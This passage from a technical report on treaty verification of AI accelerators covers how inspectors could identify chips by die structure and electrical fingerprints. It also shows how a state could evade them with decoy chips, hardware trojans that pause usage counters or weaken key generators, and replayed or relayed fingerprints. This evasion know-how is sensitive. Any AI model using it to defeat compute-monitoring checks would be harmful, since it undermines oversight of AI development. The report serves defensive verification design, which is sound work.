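| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 108 million |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard circuit row | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Spacing of the next wires up | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of transistor fins relative to width | 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |

Ahmad and Wagner caution that the fin measurements are approximate because they come from only a few cuts. The wire spacing is a more reliable clue, since it repeats across the die. N+3 has three second-level wires for every two gates, while N6 has one for each gate. SMIC's earlier N+2 process also has the three-to-two pattern, which TSMC did not use on N7, although Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a view that N+2 closely copies N7. Inspectors could therefore measure a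 difference even between N7 and a process reputed to copy it.

Commercial laboratories already identify chips in this way. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030's process from its structure and dimensions, after months of speculation. Without help from Huawei, TechInsights also found dies made by Taiwan's TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's flagship accelerator, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's response that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent one.

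A forger could try to imitate these dimensions. Wider spacing is easier to print than narrow spacing, so SMIC could probably reproduce some features of TSMC's older processes if it developed a separate process, but it could not yet do this for the H100's denser process. Inspectors usually have to destroy a chip to make a cross-section, so they could examine only a sample this way, but they can get some of the evidence without cutting. Ahmad and Wagner used three-dimensional X-ray images to estimate the size of the Kirin's memory dies, and the result fitted a known CXMT process.

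None of this would expose an altered Ascend. Its die would show that SMIC had made it, as the papers stated.

### The cost of using a working chip as a decoy

A state would gain nothing by swapping an H100 for an equally good replica, since it could run the replica at the secret site instead. With current Chinese technology, the replica might be worth more than the chip it replaced. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM. A replica with the arithmetic speed of an H100 would need the silicon of two 950DTs, which together are worth about $40,000. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025.

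Those accelerators would otherwise be in use. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 Chinese companies competing for SMIC's limited production. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders from customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. To pass a memory test, each replica would also use up HBM, the part that China has the most trouble obtaining.

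The state would also need somewhere to make the replicas. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is now too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. The dies would probably have to come from a known fab, where inspectors might be counting wafers. If the state could get 4,000 dies past them, it would not need to forge anything. It could build 2,000 Ascend 950s and hide them, gaining as much computing power as it would by diverting 1,000 H100s.

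A swap makes more sense when the decoy lacks something the state needs elsewhere. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, but the 950DT reads its memory 2.5 times as fast. A state could put the more plentiful 950PR in a declared rack, program it to identify itself as a 950DT, and send the real 950DT to a secret site. Huawei and SMIC control the design, firmware and keys, so the disguise would be easy. The decoy would run at full speed on a test that measures only arithmetic. Inspectors would catch it by timing a calculation that constantly reads from memory. X-raying the package would also reveal the swap, because the 950PR's memory appears to sit farther from the logic dies.

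Faulty chips are another cheap source of decoys. At a yield of 30 percent, SMIC discards or downgrades more than two dies for every good one, and some of these still partly work. The state could mount one of these partly working dies in an ordinary Ascend package with a valid key, which would make a working replica at almost no cost. The replica would fail a speed test, however, because it would have fewer working arithmetic units or a lower clock speed.

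## How a hidden circuit could make a chip only appear to comply

A state that makes its own accelerators could build a hardware trojan into them, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits that alters its behaviour under chosen conditions. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) divides a trojan into a trigger, which detects the chosen condition, and a payload, which changes the chip's behaviour.

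Suppose an accelerator counts its operations for a signed usage record. A trojan could pause the counter when a particular 64-bit number appears in the data and restart it when a second one appears. The state's programmers would put these numbers at the start and end of a forbidden job. Inspectors who ran their own programs would find the counter accurate, because their data would almost certainly not contain the number that pauses it.

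A state that cheats on a treaty runs the chips itself, so it can trigger a trojan through its own software, whereas spies who plant one in someone else's computer need a way to activate it remotely. Baker and colleagues therefore consider strong hardware checks most necessary when the inspected state operates the chips and they come from an untrusted supplier. Inspectors can protect their own equipment more easily, either by buying it from suppliers they trust or by running the same calculation on devices from several makers and comparing the answers.

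### The functions a trojan would target

Most of an accelerator's transistors do arithmetic or store and move data. The state wants these to work properly, since its forbidden work also needs correct results. It would instead alter the few circuits that report on the chip or restrict it, such as the usage counter, the boot check and the signing block. Each of them produces a number, a signature or a yes-or-no decision that the rest of the system accepts without checking, so changing a handful of gates can falsify a whole record.

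The usage counter passes a number to the signing block, which signs whatever it receives. If a trojan pauses the counter, the record will be wrong but its signature will be valid. The certificates that Baker and colleagues propose have a similar weak point. Each chip would keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, so that inspectors would notice if the state withheld one. If a trojan left a certificate out of the count, the state could delete that certificate without inspectors noticing.

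The boot check sets one bit to show whether the firmware's signature is valid. A trojan that forced this bit to "valid" would let the chip run any firmware the state chose. Yang and colleagues built a similar trojan in the OR1200, a small open-source processor. It changed the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system, which gave an ordinary program full control. If a trojan bypassed the boot check on an accelerator, unapproved firmware might submit the approved version's hashes for signing. Designers can make this harder by having the boot ROM record the hashes itself, so the state would have to alter that circuit too. Boot ROMs can also have accidental flaws, and Baker and colleagues mention some in Apple's that no software update could fix.

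If a trojan leaks the signing block's private key or makes it predictable, the state can sign false records on any computer without tampering with the counter or the boot check.

### How trojans get into a chip

A trojan can enter through the design source, the layout, the masks or the fab's process. An engineer could also tamper with the software that turns the source into a circuit. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) point out in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that such software has millions of lines of code, so a few extra lines could easily go unnoticed.

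The simplest trojan consists of extra logic gates. *VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines one in a small encryption component. It leaked the secret key through a status light after a certain sequence of three bytes, and needed seven extra flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. Yang and colleagues designed a larger one for comparison, with 91 standard cells (small ready-made circuits used to build chips). It covered 382 square micrometres, or about 0.02 percent of their 2.1-square-millimetre chip.

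A trojan can stay the same size in a larger chip. If each of those 91 cells had 20 transistors, the same circuit would account for about one in every 44 million transistors in an H100. Inspectors who photographed the right spot would see the extra cells and wires, but they would also have to know that these didn't belong there.

A chip can be altered without adding any cells, by swapping one standard cell for another of the same width. The useful swaps are mostly between cells with opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used such swaps to create a backdoor in a small processor. The swapped cells looked alike in their electron-microscope images. One employee with access to the chip's design files could make the swap without the rest of the fab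 knowing.

A fab can also alter a chip without changing any cells or wires. Fabs make silicon conduct by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, and the type of dopant in each region determines how a transistor behaves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that using the wrong type in a few places can permanently set a gate's output to 1 or 0.

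They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, which an attacker would normally have no hope of guessing. The trojan held most of the generator's stored bits constant, so that its output depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. The numbers still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who knew the constants would have only 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which takes a computer seconds or minutes. According to the paper's extended version, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the alteration affects 4 of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop it fixes. The trojan fixes 224 of the 256 flip-flops, so it alters fewer than 900 transistors.

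If an accelerator generated its signing key with such a generator, the state could work out the key without opening the chip. Inspectors would see nothing unusual in the wiring, so they would have to image the layer where the wiring meets the transistors. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer.

Becker and colleagues also used doping to make a circuit leak its key without any trigger. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power draw depended on the secret data. The circuit still gave the right answer to every input, so comparing outputs could not have exposed the change. In simulation, someone who knew about the alteration could recover the key from the power draw, while the common attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before.

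Yang and colleagues built their main trojan from analog parts, which respond to gradual changes in voltage rather than only to 1s and 0s. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and loses it when the wire is idle. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, but a program written to do so can switch it fast enough to fill the capacitor and trigger the payload. The team had the processor manufactured and tested ten chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius. The attack worked every time, and five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it.

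Yang and colleagues report that this trojan takes up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. Its trigger measures only 6.4 by 2 micrometres and fits into the spare space in most layouts. Checks on the digital design would miss it because it isn't part of that design. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues proposed putting a detector on the chip. Becker and colleagues' objection to detection circuits in general is that an attacker can alter them too.

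| Type of trojan | Published size | What a microscope could show |
|---|---|---|
| Added logic | 382 square micrometres, 0.02 percent of the host chip | Extra cells and wires |
| Exchanged cells | No added area | The right number of cells, but some of the wrong type |
| Altered doping | 4 of 32 transistors in each affected flip-flop, none added | Normal wiring, with a difference only in the doping |
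| Analog circuit | About 13 square micrometres for the trigger, 0.0006 percent of the host chip | One or two extra cells in spare space |

### Why testing rarely sets off the trigger

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Manufacturers test every chip this way to find defects. They choose inputs that exercise the gates in the design, but Becker and colleagues note that testers can't choose inputs to exercise a trojan's gates because they don't know about those gates.

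Inspectors could try random inputs instead. A 64-bit trigger has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Inspectors testing one billion random values a second would need about 585 years on average to hit the right one. The three-byte trigger that Saha and colleagues examined has only 24 bits, so the same test would find it in about 17 milliseconds on average.

Inspectors with access to 100,000 declared chips could divide the search among them and expect to find the 64-bit value in about two days. But the state could easily use a 128-bit trigger, which might take a few hundred more transistors, and the same chips would then need about 10^17 years. These figures assume that inspectors know where in the chip to send the values and would notice the effect. To catch a paused counter, for example, they would have to compare the count with the operations the chip had really performed at that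 moment.

A trigger can be a physical condition instead of a number. Yang and colleagues found that their circuit's behaviour varied with temperature, and they suggest that an attacker could make cold part of the trigger. Inspectors who tested such a chip in a warm data center would never see the payload activate.

Many chips also test themselves. Intel's generator does so whenever it starts, by running fixed inputs through its circuits and comparing a 32-bit summary of the results with a stored value. An altered circuit has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of producing the same summary. Becker and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the inputs can simulate different constants until one set gives the right summary, which takes a few billion attempts. Dubrova and colleagues propose setting the test inputs only after the chip has left the fab, so that a dishonest foundry can't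 prepare for them. A dishonest designer could still build a self-test that always reports a pass.

If inspectors have the design source, they can search for a trojan without guessing its trigger. Formal verification checks mathematically whether any input could make a circuit break a stated rule. Saha and colleagues built an AI assistant, VeriChat, that runs such checks. Given the source of the encryption component, it found the seven surplus flip-flops, activated the trojan in simulation and proved that the component could leak its key. This was an easy case because the component was tiny and its source contained a signal named "trojan_armed". A hostile designer would use innocent names, and an accelerator has far more circuitry to check. Inspectors would also have to state the rule correctly and confirm that the source they checked matched the installed chip.

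### A dishonest foundry and a dishonest designer

In the experiments with doping, exchanged cells and analog circuits, the researchers all assume that the designer is honest. Yang and colleagues imagine an attacker who receives a finished layout and cannot enlarge the chip or move its parts. Dorschel and colleagues likewise assume that the design contains no trojan when it leaves the design house. Such an attacker has to make very small changes to escape the designer's notice.

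A designer working for the inspected state could write the pause into the source code of the usage counter. The circuit wouldn't need to be tiny if it had a plausible purpose. Accelerators legitimately contain test modes and debugging features, and Dubrova and colleagues mention that manufacturers may add redundant circuits to raise their yield. Inspectors might accept a feature that pauses the counter during debugging, particularly if the documents said it was switched off in finished chips. The designer could also include a deliberate mistake, which inspectors could hardly tell from an accidental one.

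If an agreement requires a state to disclose its chip designs, the state could give inspectors a clean design and have its fab alter the doping or swap cells during production. Inspectors therefore have to verify both that the disclosed design contains no trojans and that the chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list the second task as an open research problem.

Inspectors would reduce their work by focusing on the security block, ideally an open-source design simple enough for formal verification. They would still have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip, because Baker and colleagues warn that the block could be a decoy. A flawless security block might sign the output of one counter while the arithmetic units are connected to another.

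### Evidence from real chips

Researchers have built working hardware trojans, but there is little public evidence of their use. In 2013, Becker and colleagues said that nobody had found a real hardware trojan and that all the examples came from academia. In 2015, Dubrova and colleagues described claims that some PCs contained altered circuits for remote access, and suspicions about the random number generators in some processors, but neither had been confirmed. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that trojans are rare, because few buyers take chips apart to look for them.

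Counterfeit chips are better documented than chips with hidden circuits. Becker and colleagues recount that in 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them meant for equipment such as train brakes, fighter-jet radar systems and missile controls. The case showed that fake chips can get into sensitive supply chains, but it did not involve hidden functions.

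The best-known allegation of hidden hardware is disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Super Micro, and that the boards had reached companies including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by the story but did not produce an altered board for outsiders to examine. The alleged chips were separate parts on the board, which inspectors could find far more easily than a change inside a die.

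### China's questions about the H20

China has raised similar suspicions about American accelerators. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had developed the H20 to comply with US export controls. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the summons came about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume.

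In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator based its concern on a claim that US AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. That May, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. A proposal to require such features is not evidence that the H20 already had them, and the regulator did not cite any examination of the chip.

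Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that the company's chips should not have such features and opposed proposals to require them.

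By November 2026 Nvidia was saying in its official filings that it was effectively shut out of China's data center market, but it attributed this to US export controls. Chinese buyers still wanted its chips. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), Reuters reviewed Chinese procurement notices and other documents and found more than $3 billion of projects tied to restricted Nvidia processors. The buyers included state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. They may have dismissed the regulator's concern, or decided that the chips' performance was worth the risk.

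A treaty might require some of the features that Nvidia said its chips should not have. Inspectors would regard location reports and expiring licences as safeguards, but the state running the chips might see them as ways for a foreign power to track the chips or shut them down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could disable another's chips. Chinese inspectors would need Nvidia's design source to check its denial themselves. Baker and colleagues think such disclosures might harm companies less than they fear, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips.

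## Recognising an individual chip by its electrical fingerprint

Inspectors who suspect that a key has been copied from one chip to another need a physical way to tell the two apart. No two dies are identical, and some of the differences change a chip's electrical behaviour enough to measure. A stable pattern of such differences is an intrinsic fingerprint. Researchers call a circuit that produces such a fingerprint a "physically unclonable function" because even the manufacturer has no practical way to make a second chip with the same pattern.

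### Why chips from the same mask differ

A mask fixes where each transistor and wire goes, but it does not control individual atoms. If part of a transistor is designed to contain 100 dopant atoms, chance alone makes the number vary by about 10 from one transistor to the next. Printed lines also have slightly rough edges, and each layer varies in thickness. As a result, transistors with the same layout turn on at slightly different voltages and switch at slightly different speeds.

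Designers leave enough margin that these differences don't affect the chip's answers. To identify a chip, engineers look for a circuit where a tiny difference determines a value they can read, such as SRAM, the fast memory on the die. An SRAM cell has two inverters, each with its output connected to the other's input, and it settles at either 0 or 1. When the power comes on, both inverters start to switch, and a slight mismatch between them determines the value. A cell with a clear mismatch starts with the same value nearly every time, while a well-balanced cell starts with a random one. Across thousands of cells, the starting values form a pattern that mostly repeats each time the same chip is powered on and differs from the pattern on every other chip.

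### What inspectors could measure

| Measurement | Equipment | Must the chip run special software? | Hardware in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up values of SRAM | Host computer | Yes, before anything overwrites the memory | Older Nvidia graphics cards |
| Delays inside the chip | Host computer | Yes | Data center GPUs, including the H200 |
| Decay of DRAM | Host computer that can stop the memory's refresh | Yes | Embedded systems |
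| Overall speed and power | Host computer and the chip's sensors | Yes, an ordinary workload | More than 26,000 GPUs |
| Impedance of the power supply network | Network analyser wired to the board | No, but someone must halt the clock | Microcontrollers and programmable chips |
| Reflected radio-frequency signals | Transmitter and receiver | Not in principle | System still in development |

In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) read the start-up values of the memory in 17 GPUs on Nvidia's GTX 295 graphics cards. Their short program copied the memory out before anything else used it, and recovered 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes in each GPU. About 5 percent of the bits changed when they switched a GPU off and on again, while 40 to 60 percent differed between GPUs.

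The method stopped working when a later version of Nvidia's driver began clearing much of the memory before the team could read it, and on a newer Nvidia card the team could not read the values at all. Vendors have a good reason to clear memory, since leftover contents can leak one user's data to another. A treaty could call for vendors to leave a small block readable, but existing accelerators would not have one.

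Signal delays are more promising for hardware already in use. The textbook method uses a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose output flips at a rate set by the delay around the loop. Comparing the speeds of two identically designed loops gives one bit of the fingerprint. Van Aubel and colleagues point out that most fingerprints of this kind need circuits added for the purpose. On an ordinary GPU, researchers write programs that time the circuits already there.

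*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) recognised individual GPUs from a web page. Its program gave a slow calculation to a few of the GPU's execution units at a time and timed each round. Among ten computers with identical Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, it picked the right one 95.8 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. To check that the program was recognising the chip and not the rest of the computer, the researchers swapped the processors of two older machines whose graphics were built into the processor. The identification followed the processor, while swapping the hard drives made no difference.

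In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed how long each of the 142 processing units on an L40, a data center chip, took to fetch data from a shared memory on the die. The delay ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on where the unit and the data sat. Repeated readings typically differed by less than a hundredth of a cycle. Two L40s had almost the same average delay, but their maps of delays had a correlation of only 0.63, and a program could always tell the two chips apart.

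Part of that difference may not be random. The L40's die has 144 processing units, and Nvidia switches off two on each chip. Alpay and Başaran think the choice of units probably contributes to the map, along with manufacturing variation. There are 10,296 possible pairs, but a state that makes its own chips could switch off the same pair in a decoy as in the chip it replaces. Inspectors should therefore rely only on differences that remain between chips with the same units switched off.

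The test closest to what a treaty would need is in Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). Their program makes a GPU's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. A number called a seed sets random delays before each race, so every seed gives a different fingerprint. They ran the program on 24 Nvidia H200s, using two seeds and ten runs of 2.9 seconds for each. After registering eight of the ten runs, they matched a remaining run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they took two new runs and kept the better match, they made no errors.

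A memory-decay fingerprint would come from the accelerator's HBM, a form of DRAM. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh the charge many times a second. If the controller stops refreshing a region, the leakiest cells lose their contents first, and the pattern of lost bits differs from chip to chip. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) cites two papers from 2016 that used this effect in embedded systems and other commodity devices. On an accelerator, the method would identify the memory stacks but not the logic die beside them. It would need firmware that can stop the refresh and turn off error correction, which would otherwise repair some of the lost bits.

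A GPU's overall speed is the easiest property to measure but makes a poor identifier. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) collected 18,800 hours of measurements from five large clusters. On one cluster with 416 Nvidia V100s, the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 9 percent between chips, and the differences persisted from day to day. Even if inspectors could measure the time to within 0.1 percent, a 9 percent range contains only about 90 distinguishable values. In a register of 100,000 chips, more than 1,000 would share each value on average. Cooling also affects speed, and firmware can change a chip's clock speed to imitate another chip.

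### Measurements that bypass the chip's software

All the methods described so far need the chip or its host computer to report a result. Inspectors can avoid this by measuring the impedance of the power supply network, which is its opposition to alternating current. A vector network analyser sends a wave into the network and measures the reflection. If S is the ratio of the reflected wave to the wave sent, and Z₀ is the impedance of the analyser's cable (usually 50 ohms), the impedance of the network is

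Z = Z₀ × (1 + S) / (1 − S)

The analyser repeats this at many frequencies. *Silicon Echoes* (Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) explains that the result depends mostly on the voltage regulator and the board's capacitors at low frequencies, and on the package and die at high ones. Inspectors can therefore tell roughly whether a change lies in the board or in the chip.

Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, tested 22 microcontrollers of two models with a portable analyser, at 5,000 frequencies between 1 megahertz and 1 gigahertz. The chips did not have to run test software, but the method assumes that the inspector can stop the clock, because a chip's impedance fluctuates while it is working. To separate genuine chips from counterfeits, the team averaged the measurements of the genuine ones into a single reference and treated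 the differences between those chips as noise. Recognising an individual chip depends on those differences, and the experiment did not test whether they are large and stable enough.

A method that works on a microcontroller may not work on an accelerator. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at roughly 1 volt, so its supply network carries hundreds of amps, and the network's impedance can be as low as a thousandth of an ohm. At that impedance, more than 99.99 percent of a wave sent through a 50-ohm cable reflects back, and a 10 percent change in the impedance alters the reflection by only about four parts in a million. Engineers have better ways to measure such low impedances, but inspectors would need to show that these methods can still detect the die through a board crowded with other components.

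Some researchers put the analyser on the chip instead. *BackMon* (Mosavirik and Tajik, 2024) did this on a 16-nanometre chip with programmable logic, whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. *ChipletQuake* (2025) used a similar approach to detect changes in neighbouring dies and in the layer that connects them. This would be useful for accelerators with memory in the same package. But users can't rearrange an accelerator's circuits, so its designer would have to build the analyser in, and that designer may be working for the inspected state.

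Radio-frequency methods also look for reflections, and some need no electrical contact. In *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification* (2025), Chuang, Lai and Griffith describe a system that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is developing to find counterfeit chips quickly and cheaply. They warn that existing radio methods need precise set-ups and advanced signal processing. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration of a related method for protecting a whole server, in which radio waves inside the running server's case revealed tampering. Inspectors could use this method to detect that someone had opened the case, but not to identify the chip inside.

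So far, researchers have recognised individual data center GPUs only through software, and have tried software-free methods only on much simpler chips.

### How often a fingerprint would give the wrong answer

Inspectors record a chip's n-bit fingerprint at enrolment and read it again at an inspection. The distance between the two readings is the fraction of the n bits that differ. Inspectors accept the chip if this distance is no greater than a threshold t. A false rejection occurs when they reject the enrolled chip, and a false acceptance when they accept a different one.

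Let p be the probability that a bit differs between two readings of the same chip, and q the probability that it differs between two unrelated chips. If the bits are independent, the error rates are

False rejection = sum over k > tn of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

False acceptance = sum over k ≤ tn of C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

With a 256-bit fingerprint, 10 percent noise and a threshold of 25 percent, or 64 bits, the enrolled chip will differ from its record in 25.6 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.8. An unrelated chip will differ in half the bits, or 128, on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. The threshold is therefore eight standard deviations from both averages. Summing the exact binomial probabilities gives a false rejection rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² and a false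 acceptance rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Two chips are unlikely to be confused by chance if the fingerprint is good. A register of 100,000 chips contains about 5 billion pairs, but the chance that at least one pair would be close enough to confuse is about 1 in 800,000. A state could also search for a lookalike on purpose, but if it compared a million spare chips with all 100,000 registered ones, its chance of finding a match would be about 1 in 40,000. The GTX 295 did better than this example assumes, with 5 percent noise and millions of readable bits.

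However, the bits have to be independent. If neighbouring circuits vary together, 256 bits might carry no more information than 64 independent ones. About 1 in 26,000 unrelated chips would then pass at the same threshold, and a register of 100,000 chips would contain nearly 200,000 pairs that could be mistaken for each other.

The fingerprints from timing tests are lists of numbers instead of bits, so researchers measure distance differently. Tee and Happel add up the absolute differences between two lists. Readings from the same H200 were usually much closer together than readings from different ones, but readings from the same chip occasionally varied a lot.

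Their accuracy figures also come from an easier test than an inspector would face. Their program picked the closest match among 24 registered chips, and the right chip was always among them. If a state installed an unregistered chip, the program would still name the closest registered one. Inspectors would need a threshold for rejecting unregistered chips, and 24 chips are too few to set one for a register of 100,000. Even the error-free result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5 percent, which would mean up to 1,500 mistakes in such a register.

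Laor and colleagues' results suggest how much accuracy can fall outside a laboratory. They collected readings from 2,550 volunteers' devices and could not control what else was running on them. With one earlier set of readings per device to compare against, their program identified the right device only 5.4 percent of the time. That was still about a hundred times better than guessing, and inspectors could control the test conditions far more than is possible through a web page.

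### Ageing, temperature and repairs

Voltage and heat damage the insulating layers in transistors and slow them down, so a chip that has been used heavily for years differs slightly from when it was new. Safa and colleagues sped up this ageing by running one chip of each model for nine days at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3. At some frequencies, the aged chips then differed from the average by more than three standard deviations of the normal spread between chips. Such differences can help detect second-hand chips sold as new, but they could also lead an inspector to mistake a genuine chip that has aged for a substitute.

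Suppose ageing raises the noise in the 256-bit example from 10 to 20 percent. About 2 percent of honest chips would then fail, or some 2,000 in a register of 100,000. Raising the threshold would let them pass, but would also make it easier for other chips to pass. A better solution is to replace the enrolment record after each successful inspection, so that every comparison covers only the ageing since the last visit. If noise rose by two percentage points a year and inspectors came annually, each comparison would have 12 percent noise, and only a few honest chips in a billion would fail.

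Nobody yet knows how fast the fingerprints of accelerators drift. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, kept an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and found that its map of delays hardly changed. Laor and colleagues followed 21 computers for 24 days and found that identification became slightly less accurate with one browser. Data center accelerators typically stay in service for years, much longer than either test.

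Temperature and workload can change a chip's readings over much shorter periods. In the air-cooled clusters that Sinha and colleagues studied, GPU temperatures differed by 30 degrees Celsius or more. When Alpay and Başaran trained a program on readings from an idle L40, it could identify the chip's individual processing units almost perfectly while the chip was idle, but it got only 8.5 percent right under load. Training it on readings taken under load raised the figure to 91.4 percent. The average delay of each unit had barely changed, so the errors came from changes in the finer detail of the readings. Inspectors can deal with this by taking every reading under the same conditions, or by enrolling each chip under several.

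Repairs can also complicate identification, because each fingerprint identifies only the part that produces it. If a technician moves an accelerator to a new board, its SRAM and internal delays stay the same, but the low-frequency part of its impedance changes. If a packaging plant replaces a memory stack, a fingerprint based on memory decay changes even though the logic die is the same. Inspectors should therefore record separate fingerprints for the board, the logic die and the memory where they can, and note which one changed.

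A cheating state could also use repairs to hide the diversion of chips. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, and the state could report a few working chips as failures and send them to a secret site. Inspectors could require the state to keep every failed chip for them. But a dead chip can't run a timing test, and Mosavirik and colleagues explain that much of a die's contribution to the impedance disappears when its transistors have no power. Inspectors would have to identify dead chips from markings or images recorded at enrolment.

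### False readings and replayed answers

Any reading that passes through the inspected state's software could be false. Van Aubel and colleagues warn that someone with full control of a computer could read its SRAM fingerprint and use it to impersonate the machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, also distrust the GPU's built-in counters. They propose instead that an outside party send the GPU fresh problems, check the answers and time the replies with its own clock. They present these timings as indications of activity, not proof.

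A fingerprint that never changes is particularly easy to fake. Alpay and Alpay suggest combining their map of delays with network timing, so that a chip in another country could not respond on behalf of the declared chip. But a state that had once recorded the map could program a decoy to return it. The hashes in their certificates would reveal later changes to the data but can't show that the data came from a real measurement.

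Tee and Happel's seeds protect against replay. At enrolment, inspectors would record a chip's fingerprints for many random seeds and keep the seeds and fingerprints secret. For each test they would send an enrolled seed they had not used in any earlier test, so a recording of an earlier test would not help. The supply is limited because inspectors can check only the seeds they have enrolled. Enrolling 100 seeds with eight runs each would take about 39 minutes per chip, though inspectors could enrol many chips at once.

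This works only if the state does not see the enrolment runs. If the runs took place on the state's host computers, those computers could log all 100 seeds and their answers, and a decoy could later look them up. Inspectors therefore need to control the host computer from the first reading. Firmware inside the accelerator could still keep a secret log, which is a reason to check the firmware before enrolment.

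Like a networked dummy, a decoy could relay the seed to the real chip at a secret site. Timing alone would be a weak defence. A run takes 2.9 seconds, so making the real chip run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so that is enough time for a round trip to a chip 2,900 kilometres away. Inspectors on site should still disconnect the equipment from outside networks.

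Finally, the state might calculate the answer without the chip. Tee and Happel say their method is secure only if nobody can simulate a GPU accurately and quickly enough to predict the outcome of the races. They have not shown that this is impossible, and they think showing it would take repeated attempts to break the method, preferably with help from people who know the chip's design. A state that designed the chip would already have such people. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, since the state would be unlikely to defeat them all.

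### A reading in the field

Inspectors could combine these precautions in the following procedure, which assumes that they enrolled each chip with the same equipment and under the same conditions.

1. They choose the chips on arrival, without telling the state in advance. They photograph the boards, note any repairs and disconnect the servers from outside networks.
2. They disconnect the accelerators from the state's host computer and attach them to one they have brought. The firmware inside each accelerator is then the only software in the path that the state controls.
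3. They halt the chip's clock and measure the impedance with their own analyser. A rigid frame should hold the probe in the same position each time, because Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2022), in *ImpedanceVerif*, found that even a probe held near a package, or slight polishing of its surface, could change the reading. Until someone demonstrates this method on accelerators, inspectors should use it to look for changes to the board or package and not to identify the die.
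4. They restart the clock and run a standard workload until the chip reaches the temperature recorded at enrolment, which they check with their own sensor.
5. They send unused seeds to all the selected chips at once, time the replies, run each seed twice and keep the closer match.
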